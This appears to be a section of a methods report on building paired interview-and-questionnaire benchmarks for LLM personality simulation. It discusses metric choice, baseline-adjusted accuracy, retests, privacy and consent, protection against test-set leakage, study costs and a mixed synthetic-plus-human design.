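Before testing any models, the team should publish which score it will use as its main one and how it will calculate it, because different scores can give very different impressions of the same predictions. In the Stanford personality results, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.83 from the interviews, far above the 0.30 typical of other studies. But Park and colleagues calculated a correlation across each person's five traits and then averaged over people. This score measures how well the model predicts which of a person's traits are high and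 which are low. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can do well by giving everyone much the same profile.

With only demographic facts, the model still had a correlation of 0.73, although its average error of 0.65 points was no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. Wang and colleagues compared their results trait by trait with an earlier analysis of the Stanford interviews, in which GPT-4o's correlations were 0.52 for conscientiousness and 0.68 for neuroticism. These correlations are strong, but well below what the profile score suggests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both kinds of correlation for simulated versions of 2,058 people, which is good practice. If the claim is about telling people apart, the main score should be the correlation across people, calculated separately for each trait.

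Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency can also flatter it. The Stanford model's 72.8% is 92% of the participants' 79.5%, but always giving the most common answer would reach 75% on that measure. A fairer calculation starts from the simple baseline:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

By this measure, the model scored two-thirds of the way from the baseline of always giving the most common answer to the participants' own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar case, in which simulated people reached 88% of the human retest figure but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

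Scoring the model against the retest is also useful, because an interview can influence a questionnaire that directly follows it. When Park and colleagues used answers given two weeks later, the accuracy of predictions based on the interview fell only from 69.4% to 68.5%, so most of that accuracy didn't depend on the shared session. They also found that people with the least education and income, whom the model predicted least accurately, had changed their own answers the most. Without a retest, readers might have blamed the model for the whole gap in accuracy.

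To compare two models, researchers should test both on the same people and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the models' scores. They can estimate this interval by repeatedly resampling the participants with replacement and recalculating both models' scores on each sample.

### Consent, access and leakage

A paired benchmark links a person's life story to their scores for traits or symptoms, so its data are far more sensitive than invented paragraphs. Removing names offers limited protection, because a neighbour could recognise someone from their job, illness and divorce. In the Stanford study, researchers replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking, and accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. This suggests that it is hard to protect privacy without losing useful information, because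 most of that information was in the facts, which are also what identify people.

The team therefore has to decide who can use the data before it asks for consent. Park and colleagues spent more than six months on this with their ethics board. They told participants that researchers would build models to imitate them, that full anonymity was hard to guarantee, and that future models might infer more from the data than current ones could. Participants can withdraw for 25 years after the study. The researchers share survey answers with academics who apply, but they haven't released the interviews.

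Researchers can only make a promise like this if they control the copies. They can delete a transcript from their own server, but not from strangers' computers or from a model that has already been trained on it. As another safeguard, Ong and colleagues let people watch the recordings before asking for permission to use them. They also left out clips about sensitive subjects such as suicide, which protected speakers but made the dataset less suitable for testing models on such conversations. Friends who rate a participant need to give consent too, and the participant shouldn't see their ratings.

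Public release also spoils the test. Wang and colleagues published their 357 transcripts, which lets anyone check their work, but later models may have seen them in training. Fully private data has the opposite fault, because outsiders can't look for mistakes. There are several ways to compromise:

- **Public examples and a private test set.** The team releases transcripts from a few volunteers who agree to publication, along with all the code, questions and summary statistics, and keeps the rest private.
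- **Hidden labels.** Researchers receive the transcripts but not the scores, and send in predictions. The organisers of a competition did this with the DAIC-WOZ test set. It protects the answer key but not the speakers' privacy.
- **A secure server.** Researchers submit a model and receive only its scores. This works well for models that anyone can download. For commercial models, the team needs a contract that stops the company from keeping the transcripts or training on them.
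- **New participants.** The team adds a fresh group every year or two, which limits the damage from any leak and shows whether old results still hold.

A limit on submissions is useful because a developer who can test hundreds of versions will eventually find one that fits the test set by luck. An outside auditor with access to the private data could check for errors such as a reversed answer scale.

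### Cost and a mixed design

The Stanford participants received $60 for the first stage and $30 for the retest, plus a bonus from the games. At those rates, 1,760 people in the first stage and 1,270 in the retest would cost about $144,000, excluding staff, transcription and friends' ratings. Shorter interviews could reduce the cost. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the personality correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 and survey accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. A team with a fixed budget would probably learn more from 1,270 half-hour interviews than from 300 long ones.

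Whether a paired study is worth the money depends on the claim it would support. A health service that plans to screen thousands of patients needs one, because the harm from a tool that doesn't work would far outweigh the cost of the study, but a game designer who wants a consistent character doesn't. Many projects fall between these two, and for them it makes sense to use synthetic items to find out how a model reaches its judgements and a smaller paired sample to check whether the results transfer to people.

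The synthetic part could start with the account of Dana's party. Researchers would write a few hundred such accounts in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether the narrator goes home at ten or at two. The average change in the model's extraversion rating would show how much weight the model gives to leaving early. The researchers would then check in real interviews whether people who mention leaving early are less extraverted by their own and their friends' descriptions. If the model gives a lot of weight to a cue that doesn't predict extraversion in real people, the researchers have found a specific fault that a low correlation alone wouldn't reveal.

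About 320 people would give a margin of error of ±0.10 at r = 0.30, for roughly $36,000 in payments at the Stanford rates. That sample is enough to distinguish a model that works moderately well from one that doesn't work, but not to rank two good ones. If the team runs a dozen or more models on both parts, it can see whether the models that do best on synthetic items also do best on people. If they do, the synthetic items can serve as a cheap first test for new models until the next group of participants is available. If the rankings disagree, the synthetic scores are still useful for studying cues, but they shouldn't influence the choice of a model for real patients.

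Simulated participants can't replace the paired sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that 23 of 31 models gave survey answers at least as repeatable as a published figure for people, but it distinguishes repeatability from answering like a human. Even with interviews and survey answers, the Stanford simulations overstated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on such simulations to plan a study could recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.
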